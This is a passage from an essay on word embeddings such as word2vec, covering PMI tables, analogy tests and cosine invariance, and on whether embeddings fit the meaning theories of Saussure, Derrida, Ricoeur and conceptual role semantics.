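The remaining 2% includes the difference between "cat" and "dog", whose cosine similarity rises from 0.97 to almost exactly 1. If we rebuild the table from the two-dimensional vectors, the PMI with "furry" is 0.62 for both words, roughly the average of the original 0.83 and 0.42. This is probably an improvement, since the original difference came from one extra occurrence (4 against 3) and could easily be chance. Compression lets evidence about one word affect the vectors of similar words, so a word can get a sensible value even for a context it never occurred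 in. But real differences may also disappear if they are small or show up in only a few contexts.

Levy and Goldberg found that matching the PMI table more closely didn't always improve test results. A version of the table with the negative values set to zero came within a tiny fraction of a percent of the best possible score on word2vec's training objective, while word2vec missed that score by between 6% and 39%, depending on its settings. Yet word2vec did better than the table compressed with singular value decomposition on one kind of test, the word analogy.

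### King, man, woman, queen

The analogy test made word2vec famous. Mikolov and colleagues reported that if you take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the closest word to the result is "queen". Similarly, "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" leads to "Paris". If such sums work in general, the step from "man" to "king" has roughly the same length and direction as the step from "woman" to "queen", and a relation between words corresponds to a direction in the space. To test this, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of the form "big is to biggest as small is to what?" In one comparison, skip-gram got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of the questions about grammar right, whereas a random guess from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never be right.

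This seemed to show that vectors capture specific relations, such as between a country and its capital, as well as general likeness. That would be important for structuralism, since difference or likeness alone does not determine a word's place among the others. But the test was flawed because the program wasn't allowed to answer with any of the three words in the question. When Linzen removed this rule, the method almost always failed. For questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", the closest word to the result was the starting word, here "scream", in 93% of cases.

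Because the program can't return the starting word, it often returns that word's nearest neighbour, which may be correct even if the analogy played no part in finding it. Linzen tried ignoring the first pair of words and returning whatever was closest to the starting word. This got 70% of the questions about plurals right, because a plural like "bananas" is close to its singular, "banana". Moving in the opposite direction to the analogy still got 45% of them right.

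The rule against repeating a word from the question also affected research on social bias. Several researchers had used results such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to show that embeddings contain stereotypes. But under this rule the program can't answer "computer programmer", even if that is the closest word. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) concluded that embeddings do contain human biases, but that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them and had exaggerated some.

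The directions may exist even though the test is flawed. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, looked for them more directly. They took 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each. For each relation, they measured how close to parallel the steps from the first word of each pair to the second were. But steps can be nearly parallel even between mismatched words. If all the countries are in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital goes roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing. So they compared the true pairs with shuffled ones. On their scale, 0.5 means the steps in the true pairs are no more parallel than those in the shuffled ones, and 1 means the two can be told apart perfectly.

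| Kind of relation | word2vec | GPT-2 (static embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as singular and plural | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Word formation with prefixes and suffixes | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Facts, such as countries and capitals | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms and opposites | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Regular directions do exist, but mostly for grammar. For facts about the world, like the relation in the Madrid and Paris example, word2vec did only slightly better than chance, and the static embeddings of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, barely did better than chance. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar gap in later work on language models, where models generally do worse on analogies that depend only on meaning than on sets that include grammatical ones.

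### Why relations can appear as directions

Word2vec solves some analogies without being trained to, and most explanations of this start from the logarithm in PMI. Suppose a noun is 16 times as likely to occur near "throne" if it is a word for royalty, and 4 times as likely to occur near "pregnant" if it is a word for a female, and that neither effect changes the other. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns these multiplications into additions of 4 and 2. If the first coordinate is for "throne", the second is for "pregnant", and we set "man" at (0, 0), then "king" is at (4, 0), "woman" at (0, 2) and "queen" at (4, 2), so king minus man plus woman is exactly queen.

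Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales worked out an explanation along these lines in 2019, which is reprinted in Allen's *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022). They identified the error terms that make real analogies only approximate. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues went further in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), using a simple model of language in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. Each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. They proved that in this model analogies hold exactly for vectors computed from PMI, as long as there are enough dimensions.

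Analogies still work after you delete every count of the related words occurring near each other, such as "king" near "queen" and "man" near "woman". Korchinski and colleagues did this with counts from Wikipedia and found that accuracy hardly fell. In the model, this happens because the difference between "king" and "queen" is spread over the counts for thousands of other words, and the deletion removes only a few of them. The same effect made "cat" and "dog" similar even though they did not occur together.

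The researchers acknowledge that the assumption of independence is unrealistic. The counts for "bank" combine its several meanings, and some attributes only make sense for words that have certain other attributes. The theory also takes the attributes as given. It explains why a difference that affects contexts in a regular way becomes a direction, but not why "queen" has the attribute "royal".

How well word2vec works depends on how it compresses the table, as well as on having enough dimensions. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, using 200 dimensions and the questions from 2013. Word2vec got 68.0% right. Compressing the PMI table with singular value decomposition got only 8.4%, because PMI falls towards minus infinity for words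 that almost never occur together, and the method uses most of its capacity on these rare pairs.

Karkada and colleagues then simplified word2vec's training objective until they could solve it exactly. Their version approximates a different table, in which each cell in the simplest case is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where *r* is the ratio inside the PMI formula. For "cat" and "furry" the value is 0.56, close to the natural-logarithm PMI of 0.58, but for two words that never occur together it is −2 instead of minus infinity. Compressing this table directly got 66.3% of the analogies right, almost as many as word2vec.

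The exact solution also shows that the model learns one dimension at a time, starting with the strongest pattern in the counts. In the Wikipedia vectors, the words closest to the first dimension were names such as "Jones" and "Scott", which suggests biography. The next two were about government and geography. By the hundredth dimension, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme. The direction for a relation such as that between "went" and "going" is mostly a combination of a few strong dimensions, several of which have to do with history or change over time. The weaker dimensions added later in training contribute more noise than signal, and the direction becomes less clear. This may be one reason some relations have much more regular directions than others.

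These results are about word2vec, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token and have many more layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to a simplified form of next-token training and concludes that concepts emerge there too, as the main components of the training text's statistics.

In full language models, directions may be only part of how relations appear. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of subjects that are far apart in a model's space, such as words for states of water and temperatures in degrees Celsius. They obtained a vector for each concept by averaging the model's internal vectors over texts that express it and subtracting the average over texts that don't. They then compared matching steps in the two subjects, such as the step from icy to boiling water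 and the step from 1 to 100 °C. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, matching steps were nearly at right angles rather than parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07.

The overall arrangement did match. Cowley and colleagues compared all the steps between water words with one another, did the same for the temperatures, and checked whether pairs of steps that were similar in one set were also similar in the other. The correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels, and at most one shuffle in 5,000 did as well as the true labels. They report the same kind of match between words for arguing and words for war, such as "criticise" and "attack". The researchers decided in advance which concepts should correspond, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the match. But it does show that a relation can be present in the pattern of distances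 within two groups of words, even when no single direction represents it.

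## Whether an embedding is a value in Saussure's sense

In *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of a recent book on language models, the reviewer recalls first coming across word2vec and thinking it "the clearest vindication of Saussurean structuralism anyone had ever produced". Much about word2vec fits Saussure. The number assigned to a token is as arbitrary as a signifier. If engineers swapped the numbers of "cat" and "mortgage", both in the training text and in the table of vectors, nothing else about the model would change. No single number in the vector for "cat" has to stand for a property of cats. The vector's relations to the other vectors are what count, as with a chess piece. It is harder to say whether training determines those relations, and whether they are the relations Saussure had in mind.

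### What training settles

The vectors affect word2vec's training objective only through the dot products of word vectors with context vectors. The table compares the invented vectors for "cat", "dog" and "mortgage" from the first section, along with a context vector (1, 1) for "furry", with two altered versions. In the rotated version, we turn every vector by 90 degrees. In the rescaled version, we double the first number of each word vector and halve the first number of the context vector.

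| | original | rotated | rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (6, 4) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (8, 3) |
| mortgage | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (8, −3) |
| furry (context) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| products with "furry" | 7, 7, 1 | 7, 7, 1 | 7, 7, 1 |
| cosine of "cat" and "dog" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| cosine of "cat" and "mortgage" | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

As we saw in the first section, rotation leaves the cosines unchanged. In any number of dimensions, rotating the word vectors w and context vectors c together also preserves their dot products, because (Rw) · (Rc) = w · c for any rotation R. Training therefore can't favour one orientation over another, which so far fits the structuralist view.

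Rescaling also preserves the products, so the rescaled vectors predict the text equally well. But it makes "cat" and "mortgage", which had nothing in common, fairly similar. Changes that mix the dimensions can even give a word a new nearest neighbour. For example, if we replace each word vector (x, y) with (12x − 8y, 3x − 4y) and adjust the context vector to match, the products are still 7, 7 and 1, but "dog" is closer to "mortgage" (0.95) than to "cat" (0.50).

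*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) gives the general rule for word2vec. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, and change all the word vectors and context vectors as follows:

w′ = Aw and c′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹c

The two matrices cancel, so w′ · c′ = w · c. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, showed that the only such transformations that always preserve the cosines are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. With 300 dimensions, A has 90,000 entries. By their formula, this leaves 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines without changing any prediction. They warn that one kind of embedding may beat another on a word similarity test because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

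Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied the rescaling problem in simple linear models that recommend items to users. In their most extreme case, a permitted rescaling made the cosine similarity of every pair of different items exactly 0. In a simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, the similarities between items varied greatly between equally good solutions. The problem disappears if training also penalises large numbers in each set of vectors separately, because the solution is then unique apart from rotation. But Steck and colleagues point out that the resulting similarities are not necessarily the best ones.

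*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts their proof but attributes the problem to the training rather than the cosine. If every vector must have length 1 throughout training, as in some newer embedding models, doubling the first number breaks the rule. Adjusting the lengths after training is too late, because the distortion is already there. This is good advice for engineers, but it doesn't help a structuralist much, because the rule about length comes from the engineer, not from the text, and a different rule could give different cosines.

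The text does largely determine the products. Steck and colleagues suggest multiplying the vectors back out into the full table and comparing words by their rows, which are the same for all the equally good solutions. So a structuralist who wants the text to determine a word's value should identify that value with the word's row of products, and treat the embedding as a compact way of storing the row. In practice, the cosines are usually sensible too. Arseniev-Koehler (2021) notes in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* that in well-trained embeddings they correlate closely with people's ratings of word similarity. Training therefore probably doesn't end up at the stranger solutions, even though the objective allows them.

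Proportions between word vectors also survive every change of this kind. If king − man + woman equals queen exactly, it still does after we multiply all four vectors by A. Saussure thought such proportions were important in language, and Gastaldi draws attention to his example of Latin *honor*. The word was originally *honos*, with the accusative *honosem*, until a sound change turned *honosem* into *honorem* and left an irregular pair. Speakers then formed *honor* from *honorem* on the model of *orator* and *oratorem*. Real word vectors form such proportions only approximately, and mostly for grammatical relations like the one in Saussure's example.

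### Similarity and opposition

Cosine similarity comes in degrees, but Saussure's oppositions don't. English *p* and *b* are simply two units, however alike they sound.

Zellig Harris, whose work inspired embeddings, was also looking for units rather than degrees of likeness, and he used distribution to identify the units of a language. Gastaldi discusses a table in which Harris recorded where various sounds occur. The *k* sounds in "car", "doctor" and "key" differ slightly and never occur in the same environment, so Harris could treat them as variants of a single unit. Word2vec starts with the units and calculates how alike they are, and words that never share a context tend to end up far apart.

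Gastaldi replies that similarity is a side effect of opposition. In the previous section's small table, compression produced a dimension that separated animals from drinks, and "cat" and "dog" came out as similar because they were both on the animal side. He compares such dimensions to the axes that Louis Hjelmslev used to describe grammatical categories. Hjelmslev's oppositions allow for overlap. "Best" normally expresses the highest degree, but people also ask "of these two, which is best?", where "better" would do. The English genitive "John's" is limited to one area of meaning, while the plain form "John" can occur anywhere, including in "the book of John", where it expresses the genitive's meaning. So structuralists can accept blurred boundaries, and graded similarity doesn't by itself rule out embeddings as values.

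The comparison with Hjelmslev's axes has another weakness. Hjelmslev never needed more than three axes for a category, and each belonged to his description of the language. Word2vec's 300 dimensions aren't axes in this sense, because its training favours no particular rotation of the space. We get an axis only by choosing a direction, such as the direction from one word to another.

Opposites are a harder case. Arseniev-Koehler explains that structuralists treat binary opposition as a basic structure of meaning, in which "good" and "evil", for example, define each other. Yet embeddings tend to put opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together.

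It makes sense to put "hot" and "cold" close together, since both are words for temperature and they differ in just one respect. But "hot" may be as close to "cold" as it is to "warm", so we can't tell from closeness which pair are opposites. It wouldn't be better if the vectors for "hot" and "cold" pointed in opposite directions, since "cat" and "tea" had a cosine similarity of −0.79 in the small table and they aren't opposites.

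Social scientists get around this by treating an opposition as a direction. They subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and measure how far along this line other words lie. According to Arseniev-Koehler, one study found that the positions of occupations on such a line correlated with the proportion of women in those jobs at around 0.9. So an embedding can contain the information needed to represent an opposition. But the researchers already knew that "he" and "she" were a contrasting pair. To find such pairs from text alone, a program could look for patterns such as "not hot but cold". Word2vec misses most of this evidence because it ignores the order of the words around its target, but a language model that uses word order can use it.

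### One series of differences or two

In Saussure's theory, a sign joins two series of differences, one among signifiers and one among signifieds. Text seems to supply only the signifiers.

*Word2Vec* (Giamarusti, 2025), a Portuguese article, calls word2vec "a Saussurean algorithm". It draws on Saussure's manuscripts and a student's notebook to argue that a word's meaning depends on the similar and dissimilar values around it, and that word2vec calculates meaning in much the same way. But in Saussure's example of the five-franc coin, the dissimilar thing is the bread that the coin buys, and for a word it is the idea. The other words in a text are like other coins, and nothing in the text corresponds to the bread.

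Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, looks for the missing half of the sign inside the model, taking the token as the signifier and the embedding as the signified. An embedding gives the token a position in a system of relations, whereas a code such as ASCII, which gives every letter a number, only replaces one signifier with another. Vromen argues that such a position is the only kind of signified a language model can have. The bond between token and embedding is arbitrary in Saussure's sense, as we saw when we swapped the numbers of "cat" and "mortgage".

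However, for Saussure the two series shape each other, just as cutting one side of a sheet of paper cuts the other. In Vromen's version, the embeddings are calculated entirely from the distribution of the tokens, so they can't add differences of their own. The signifiers also have less structure than Saussure's. Speakers can connect words through sound alone, as in the English series "teach", "peach" and "beach" (Mickus 2024, *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*). Token numbers have no sound or spelling, so a model can connect "teach" with "peach" only through the texts they occur in.

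Gastaldi argues instead that the text bears the marks of both series. Speech is continuous, he notes, so someone who hears an unfamiliar language can't tell where one word ends and the next begins, or which differences in sound matter. A learner who can't hear the difference between "plead" and "bleed" may discover it because people use one to talk about courtrooms and the other to talk about blood. Conversely, someone who sees no important difference between two watercourses may learn to distinguish them because English speakers call one a "river" and the other a "stream". Since each series helps to divide the other, distinctions in content leave traces in the forms, and a program that analyses only the forms can recover many of those distinctions.

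This explains well why word2vec works, and it supports the recovery thesis more than the sufficiency thesis. A footprint carries information about a foot because a foot made it, and in Gastaldi's example the courtroom and the blood help create the distinction between the words. He says that a theory of meaning could hardly avoid asking what perception contributes, and that perception's role in his account is far from clear. He also points out that word2vec receives text already divided into words. By his own argument, that division depends on both series, so some of the work that needed meaning was done before training began.

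### Which of Saussure's relations a model captures

In 2008, the computational linguist Magnus Sahlgren classified embeddings by whether they capture syntagmatic or paradigmatic relations. He argued that a table of the documents each word occurs in captures syntagmatic relations, because it groups words that occur together, and that a table of each word's neighbours, like the one in the previous section, captures paradigmatic relations.

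Gastaldi objects that this is only a difference of degree. Suppose a program counts the five words on each side of every word. Whenever "San" and "Francisco" occur together, eight of the ten words around one are also around the other. The resulting table of counts will make them look similar, although they follow one another and are not alternatives. Conversely, a table of how often each word occurs in each document can make two words similar even if no document contains both. Gastaldi's deeper objection is that Saussure used syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations to establish what the units of a language are, so it is a mistake to start with a list of words and then ask which relations hold between them.

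Mickus considers a model's predictions rather than its embedding table. Given "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", we expect a language model to give most of the probability to days of the week. Because these words are alternatives for the same place, Mickus concludes that language models are models of paradigmatic relations. Syntagmatic relations also matter, because the rest of the sentence limits which words will fit. Membership in the set of substitutes is a matter of degree, since "Tuesday" may be more probable than "Sunday", whereas for Harris a word either belonged to such a set or didn't.

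Mickus's account suits current language models best, because they predict a word in a particular place. Gastaldi's point about "San Francisco" applies to static vectors, which combine evidence from every place a word occurs, so both can be right.

Arseniev-Koehler approaches the match through three premises of structuralism:

- Language is relational. Signs get their meaning from other signs and not from anything outside the system.
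- Language is coherent. Behind people's inconsistent usage there is a single system that they share.
- Language can be studied as static, much as we can stop a chess game and describe where the pieces are.

Whether embeddings satisfy the relational premise depends on how we read the distributional hypothesis. On a weak reading, which Arseniev-Koehler takes from Sahlgren, a word's meaning correlates with its pattern of use, whatever that meaning is, while on a strong reading the pattern is the meaning. Both readings fit the same vectors, so a researcher can use word2vec without being a structuralist.

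Word2vec satisfies the other two premises largely by design. It produces one vector per word even if the text mixes the usage of lawyers and teenagers, so the coherence of its vectors is not evidence that the language is coherent. Each set of vectors is also a fixed snapshot of its training text. Researchers can study change by comparing snapshots, and one team used two centuries of books to show that many gender stereotypes about careers, family, science and art had weakened.

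### One word, many vectors

Unlike word2vec, current language models give "bank" a contextual embedding that differs from sentence to sentence. As *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains, transformers, the type of network behind these models, do this with a mechanism called attention. It works as follows when the model reaches the word "bank":

1. The model calculates three vectors from each token's current vector, called its query, key and value. (This use of "value" has nothing to do with Saussure's.)
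2. It multiplies the query of "bank" by the key of each token so far, including "bank" itself, and scales the results. This gives each token a score for how relevant it is to "bank".
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. It multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and adds this sum to the vector for "bank".

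Suppose "bank" starts as (1, 1), and that in "the river bank" the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank". The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the value vectors are (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), their weighted sum is (0.24, 1.58), and adding this to (1, 1) gives "bank" the new vector (1.24, 2.58). If "savings" in "the savings bank" has the same score as "river" but the value vector (2, 0), "bank" becomes (2.58, 1.24) instead. The two vectors for "bank" started out identical and now have a cosine similarity of 0.78. A real model repeats this many times with much longer vectors, so the result can reflect a whole page of text.

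Contextual embeddings match Saussure's account better in one way. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds savings have different signifieds, so for Saussure they are two signs that share a signifier. Word2vec gives both the same vector, while a transformer can distinguish them by context.

Even if "bank" has a different vector in every sentence, the parameters that produce the vectors don't change after training, and the same text normally leads to the same vectors. Saussure separated the language, which a community shares, from speech, in which individuals use it. The parameters are comparable to the language, and the vector of a particular "bank" is comparable to a piece of speech. So there is still a fixed system, though words no longer have a single position in it. The value of "bank" would have to be the whole pattern of how its vector depends on the surrounding words, and the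 parameters that produce this pattern are also used for every other word.

### Derrida and the claim that meaning is never fixed

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida took Saussure's principles further in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that if a signified consists only of differences from other signifieds, explaining a sign always leads to more signs and never to a meaning that stands on its own. He called this process *différance*, a word he coined from a French verb that means both "to differ" and "to defer". He also criticised Saussure for treating writing as a mere copy of speech, arguing that if signs are arbitrary, a written sign is as much a sign as a spoken one.

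In "Signature Event Context", Derrida adds that a letter must remain readable after its writer and intended reader have died, or it wouldn't be writing. Written words must therefore be repeatable in new contexts, including ones nobody has thought of. Since there is no last context, he concludes that no context completely fixes their meaning.

Vromen thinks this describes language models better than Saussure does. Models learn from writing separated from its writers, and attention lets each new prompt change what a word contributes. Vromen therefore proposes that meaning is a distribution over all of a sign's occurrences in different contexts. He also sees the openness of meaning in how models choose words. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one, so the same question can get different answers.

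The argument from attention is better than the argument from temperature. A random choice between "all" and "the" affects which word comes next, but it doesn't make the meaning of either word less definite. If the program always picks the most probable word, the randomness disappears, while the words presumably mean what they did before. Attention does show that a word's contribution depends on its context, but that dependence follows a fixed rule. A model can handle a sentence nobody has written before without changing any of its parameters.

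Derrida's own conclusion also goes further than his argument supports. A word that may acquire new uses tomorrow can still have a definite meaning in a sentence someone says today, just as a traveller can be in a definite country today even if the border might move next year.

In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether meanings exist before someone interprets them. They asked 32 models to interpret sentences containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", while playing characters such as a surgeon or a bus driver. They combined the correlations between the answers into a score from quantum physics, which can't exceed 2 if every word has a settled meaning regardless of context. It exceeded 2 in 36% of the usable combinations of models, words and settings. The researchers conclude that interpretation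 creates meaning instead of retrieving it. But they ran only ten trials per combination, and the scores clustered around 2, so chance could push many of them over the limit. The results are better evidence that context affects interpretation than that meaning doesn't exist before interpretation.

*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports that recent work has used Derrida's ideas to describe models as operating entirely within text. His best-known sentence, "there is no outside-text", can mislead here, because he later explained it as meaning that there is nothing outside context, and for him context includes the situations in which people speak and write. A program whose only input is text lacks most of that context.

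Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, also uses this tradition to explain language models, but returns to structuralism instead of following Derrida. His book *Language Machines* (2025) argues that language models have separated language from cognition in a way that corresponds to structuralist theories, according to Progressive Geographies' *Language and Image Minus Cognition* (2025). A review in Critical Inquiry reports his view that the humanities "lost" language when they turned to post-structuralism, the movement associated with Derrida. He thinks post-structuralism focused on Saussure's preference for speech and could not deal with numbers and other symbols. The blog *the third Yes* challenges this account of Saussure and Derrida because it affects how we interpret language models.

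In an interview with Manley, Weatherby says that models produce "real language", and he rejects the phrase "synthetic text" because he thinks all text is artificial. He has a point. A legal chess move made by a computer is a real chess move, and a well-formed English sentence is English whoever or whatever produced it. But many sentences, unlike chess moves, are about something.

### Ricoeur on the system and the sentence

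In the 1960s, another French philosopher, Paul Ricoeur, based his objection to structuralism on this difference. He argued that signs in a language system refer only to other signs, as in a dictionary where every definition leads to more words, and that reference begins with the sentence, when someone says something about something to someone else. He built on Émile Benveniste's distinction between the sign, which belongs to the system, and the sentence, which belongs to language in use.

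Ricoeur accepted the structuralist account of the system but denied that it covers everything in language. His view is a version of the component thesis, with use supplying the reference that the system lacks. Word2vec's vectors would belong to the system. Contextual embeddings come closer to what Ricoeur wanted, since a model calculates them for words in sentences. But for Ricoeur, a sentence is an act by a speaker in a situation. Someone who says "The cat is asleep" in a kitchen is talking about a particular cat, while the same words in a grammar book aren't about any cat. Given only those words, a text-only model calculates the same vectors in both cases.

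Still, Ricoeur's division between a system without reference and a sentence with it is too sharp. The sentence spoken in the kitchen picks out one cat, but the speaker chose "cat" and not "dog" because "cat" already applied to animals of that kind. If this general connection between the word and cats is part of the language, the system isn't as closed as Ricoeur thought. The connection then needs its own explanation, either from relations among signs or from the way earlier speakers used the word.

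## Conceptual role and the case for meaning without reference

For Ricoeur, signs that relate only to other signs can't be about anything until someone uses them in a sentence. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give reference a much smaller role in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that meaning comes mostly from how concepts relate to each other, so a model trained only on text can have much of it. They were replying to the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that text alone can't teach meaning, using the example of an octopus that learns words only by eavesdropping.

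### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. Many meaningful words and phrases have no referent.
2. Expressions with the same referent can differ in meaning.
3. Even with words for ordinary objects, knowing the referents doesn't explain how people apply the word.
4. So meaning comes mainly from relations between concepts.
5. People use these concepts when they write, so text carries traces of the relations, and a model can learn them.

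For the first step, Piantadosi and Hill list "justice", "wit", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion" as terms that have meaning but no referent. People can even reason about the king of San Francisco, who would presumably live in the Presidio, a park in the city. "Justice" is debatable, since it may stand for a property that some acts have. The invented phrases clearly have no referent, but they consist of words that do. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" because we know about aphids and accordions. A phrase can therefore be meaningful without a referent, but it doesn't follow that its parts can. Words like "and" and "if" are better examples, because they don't seem to stand for an object in any phrase.

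The second step relies on Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star. The example shows that reference isn't the whole of meaning, but reference could still be part of it.

The main example for the third step is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of clear glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody can have considered all these cases in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that "reference cannot be what determines the concept". This is a good argument against the idea that people learn a list of referents, but a theory of reference doesn't need a list. "Even number" applies to numbers nobody has thought of, because a rule determines which numbers are even.

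Piantadosi and Hill offer an explanation of where the rule for stamps comes from. Roughly, people call something a postage stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on those of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. This account works well for stamps, which we define by their function, but less well for cats, since a robot that catches mice and sleeps on the sofa still isn't a cat. Also, paying for a stamp and attaching it to a letter are things people do, not relations between words.

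The fourth step is the weakest, because it generalises from some words to the rest. Many cells in a spreadsheet can take their values from other cells, but if every cell did, the formulas would have no figures to work on. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, reports a similar point by the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. We can define most words using other words, but we have to take the meaning of some as self-evident to avoid circularity. Borchmann doesn't think this requires contact with the world. He says that for most people, the meaning of a mathematical axiom is its role in a formal system.

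Despite their title, Piantadosi and Hill take a weaker position than the sufficiency thesis. They call reference "just one (optional) aspect of a word's full conceptual role", relevant to some concepts and not others, as colour is. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept. They expect cameras and other sensors to enrich a model's concepts in the same way. Their position is close to the component thesis combined with the recovery thesis, and it requires only that some meaning can exist without reference.

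Piantadosi and Hill support the last step by comparing text to measurements of the moon's movement. Gravity produced those movements, so a scientist can work backwards from them to a theory of gravity. They also cite a 1980 result in which physicists reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a single changing measurement, much as one might work out an object's shape from its moving shadow. Piantadosi and Hill regard text as a similar shadow of the way people use concepts, so they find it plausible that a learner could infer some properties of the real meaning from it. At the very least, they say, the result shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could get from text. But this is an analogy, and they don't show that text meets the conditions for such a reconstruction. Astronomers also know that their figures are positions of the moon, whereas a learner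 with only the figures might find the right equation without finding out what it describes.

### Conceptual role semantics

The theory behind this argument is conceptual role semantics, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman and others developed from the 1970s. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines the meaning of a representation as its role in a person's perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes both what the person actually thinks and does and what they would think or do in other circumstances.

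Block's best example is Newtonian mechanics. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems, because the words have no definitions in other terms. Conceptual role theory also suits "and". Someone who accepts P and accepts Q can infer "P and Q", and someone who accepts "P and Q" can infer either one. It is plausible that a person who reasons this way, and finds these steps obvious, means "and" by the word, and that there is nothing more to know about it.

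Reference is harder to include. Suppose that two people each say "I am ill". The word "I" plays the same role in both their minds, but it refers to different people. Conversely, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same person but play different roles for someone who doesn't know this. Block describes two versions of the theory that can handle such cases:

- In the two-factor version, the conceptual role stops at the surface of the body. A separate theory explains reference, for example by the causal history of a word.
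- In Harman's one-factor version, the role extends into the world and includes the things people perceive and act on, so it doesn't need a separate theory of reference.

The two-factor version is a form of the component thesis. The one-factor version treats meaning as a single role, but it makes cats themselves part of the role of "cat". So neither version supports the sufficiency thesis, which allows only relations among signs. Even the role that stops at the body begins with the senses and ends with the muscles. A text-only model has no senses or muscles, so it could have at most the part of the role between them.

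The theory also has to specify which connections belong to a word's meaning. A person who mistakes coyotes for dogs connects "dog" with coyotes, but "dog" doesn't mean "dog or coyote". People infer from "this is a rattling snake" that it is dangerous, though they might not infer this from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake". If every such connection counts, a word's meaning depends on almost everything a person believes. Counting only some of them requires a way to pick them out. Block says the theory's supporters don't agree on one, so he calls it a framework and not yet a theory. The same difficulty arises for language models. The claim that bulls hate red appears in many texts, so a model will learn the connection, but it isn't part of what "bull" means.

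### Sellars and Brandom on inference

Inferentialism, a closely related view, emphasises the inferences that a community treats as correct. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces both views to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Sellars began *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) with a puzzle. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, a learner has to understand the rules first, which seems to require a language. He answered that people can learn to behave in a way that fits the rules before they can state them.

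Sellars distinguished three kinds of step that a speaker learns to make:

- Entering language from perception, as when someone sees a ripe tomato and says "this is red".
- Moving within language, as when someone infers "this is coloured" from "this is red".
- Leaving language for action, as when someone says "I'll open the door now" and opens it.

Saussure compared language to chess, which has moves but no equivalent of Sellars's transitions from observation into language and from language into action. No observation of the world obliges a player to move a knight, and no move obliges the player to do anything away from the board. A text-only model is in a similar position, because tokens are its only input and output. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars doesn't clearly explain what these moves and transitions are, but the distinction between them is enough to show that an inferentialist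 need not think of language as a closed system.

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994). For Brandom, a speaker who asserts something makes a commitment that others can enforce and ask for reasons for. Someone who says "this is an apple" is also committed to its being a fruit. The step from apple to fruit is what Sellars called a material inference, which is correct because of the meanings of "apple" and "fruit" and doesn't need the extra premise that all apples are fruit.

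Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain that Brandom distinguished strong inferentialism, which he defended, from what he called hyper-inferentialism. On the strong view, inference is enough for meaning only if it includes the perceptual situations in which people apply words. On the hyper-inferentialist view, inference is enough without them. Only hyper-inferentialism, whose best examples come from mathematics, resembles the sufficiency thesis.

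### Hilbert's points and Frege's pocket watch

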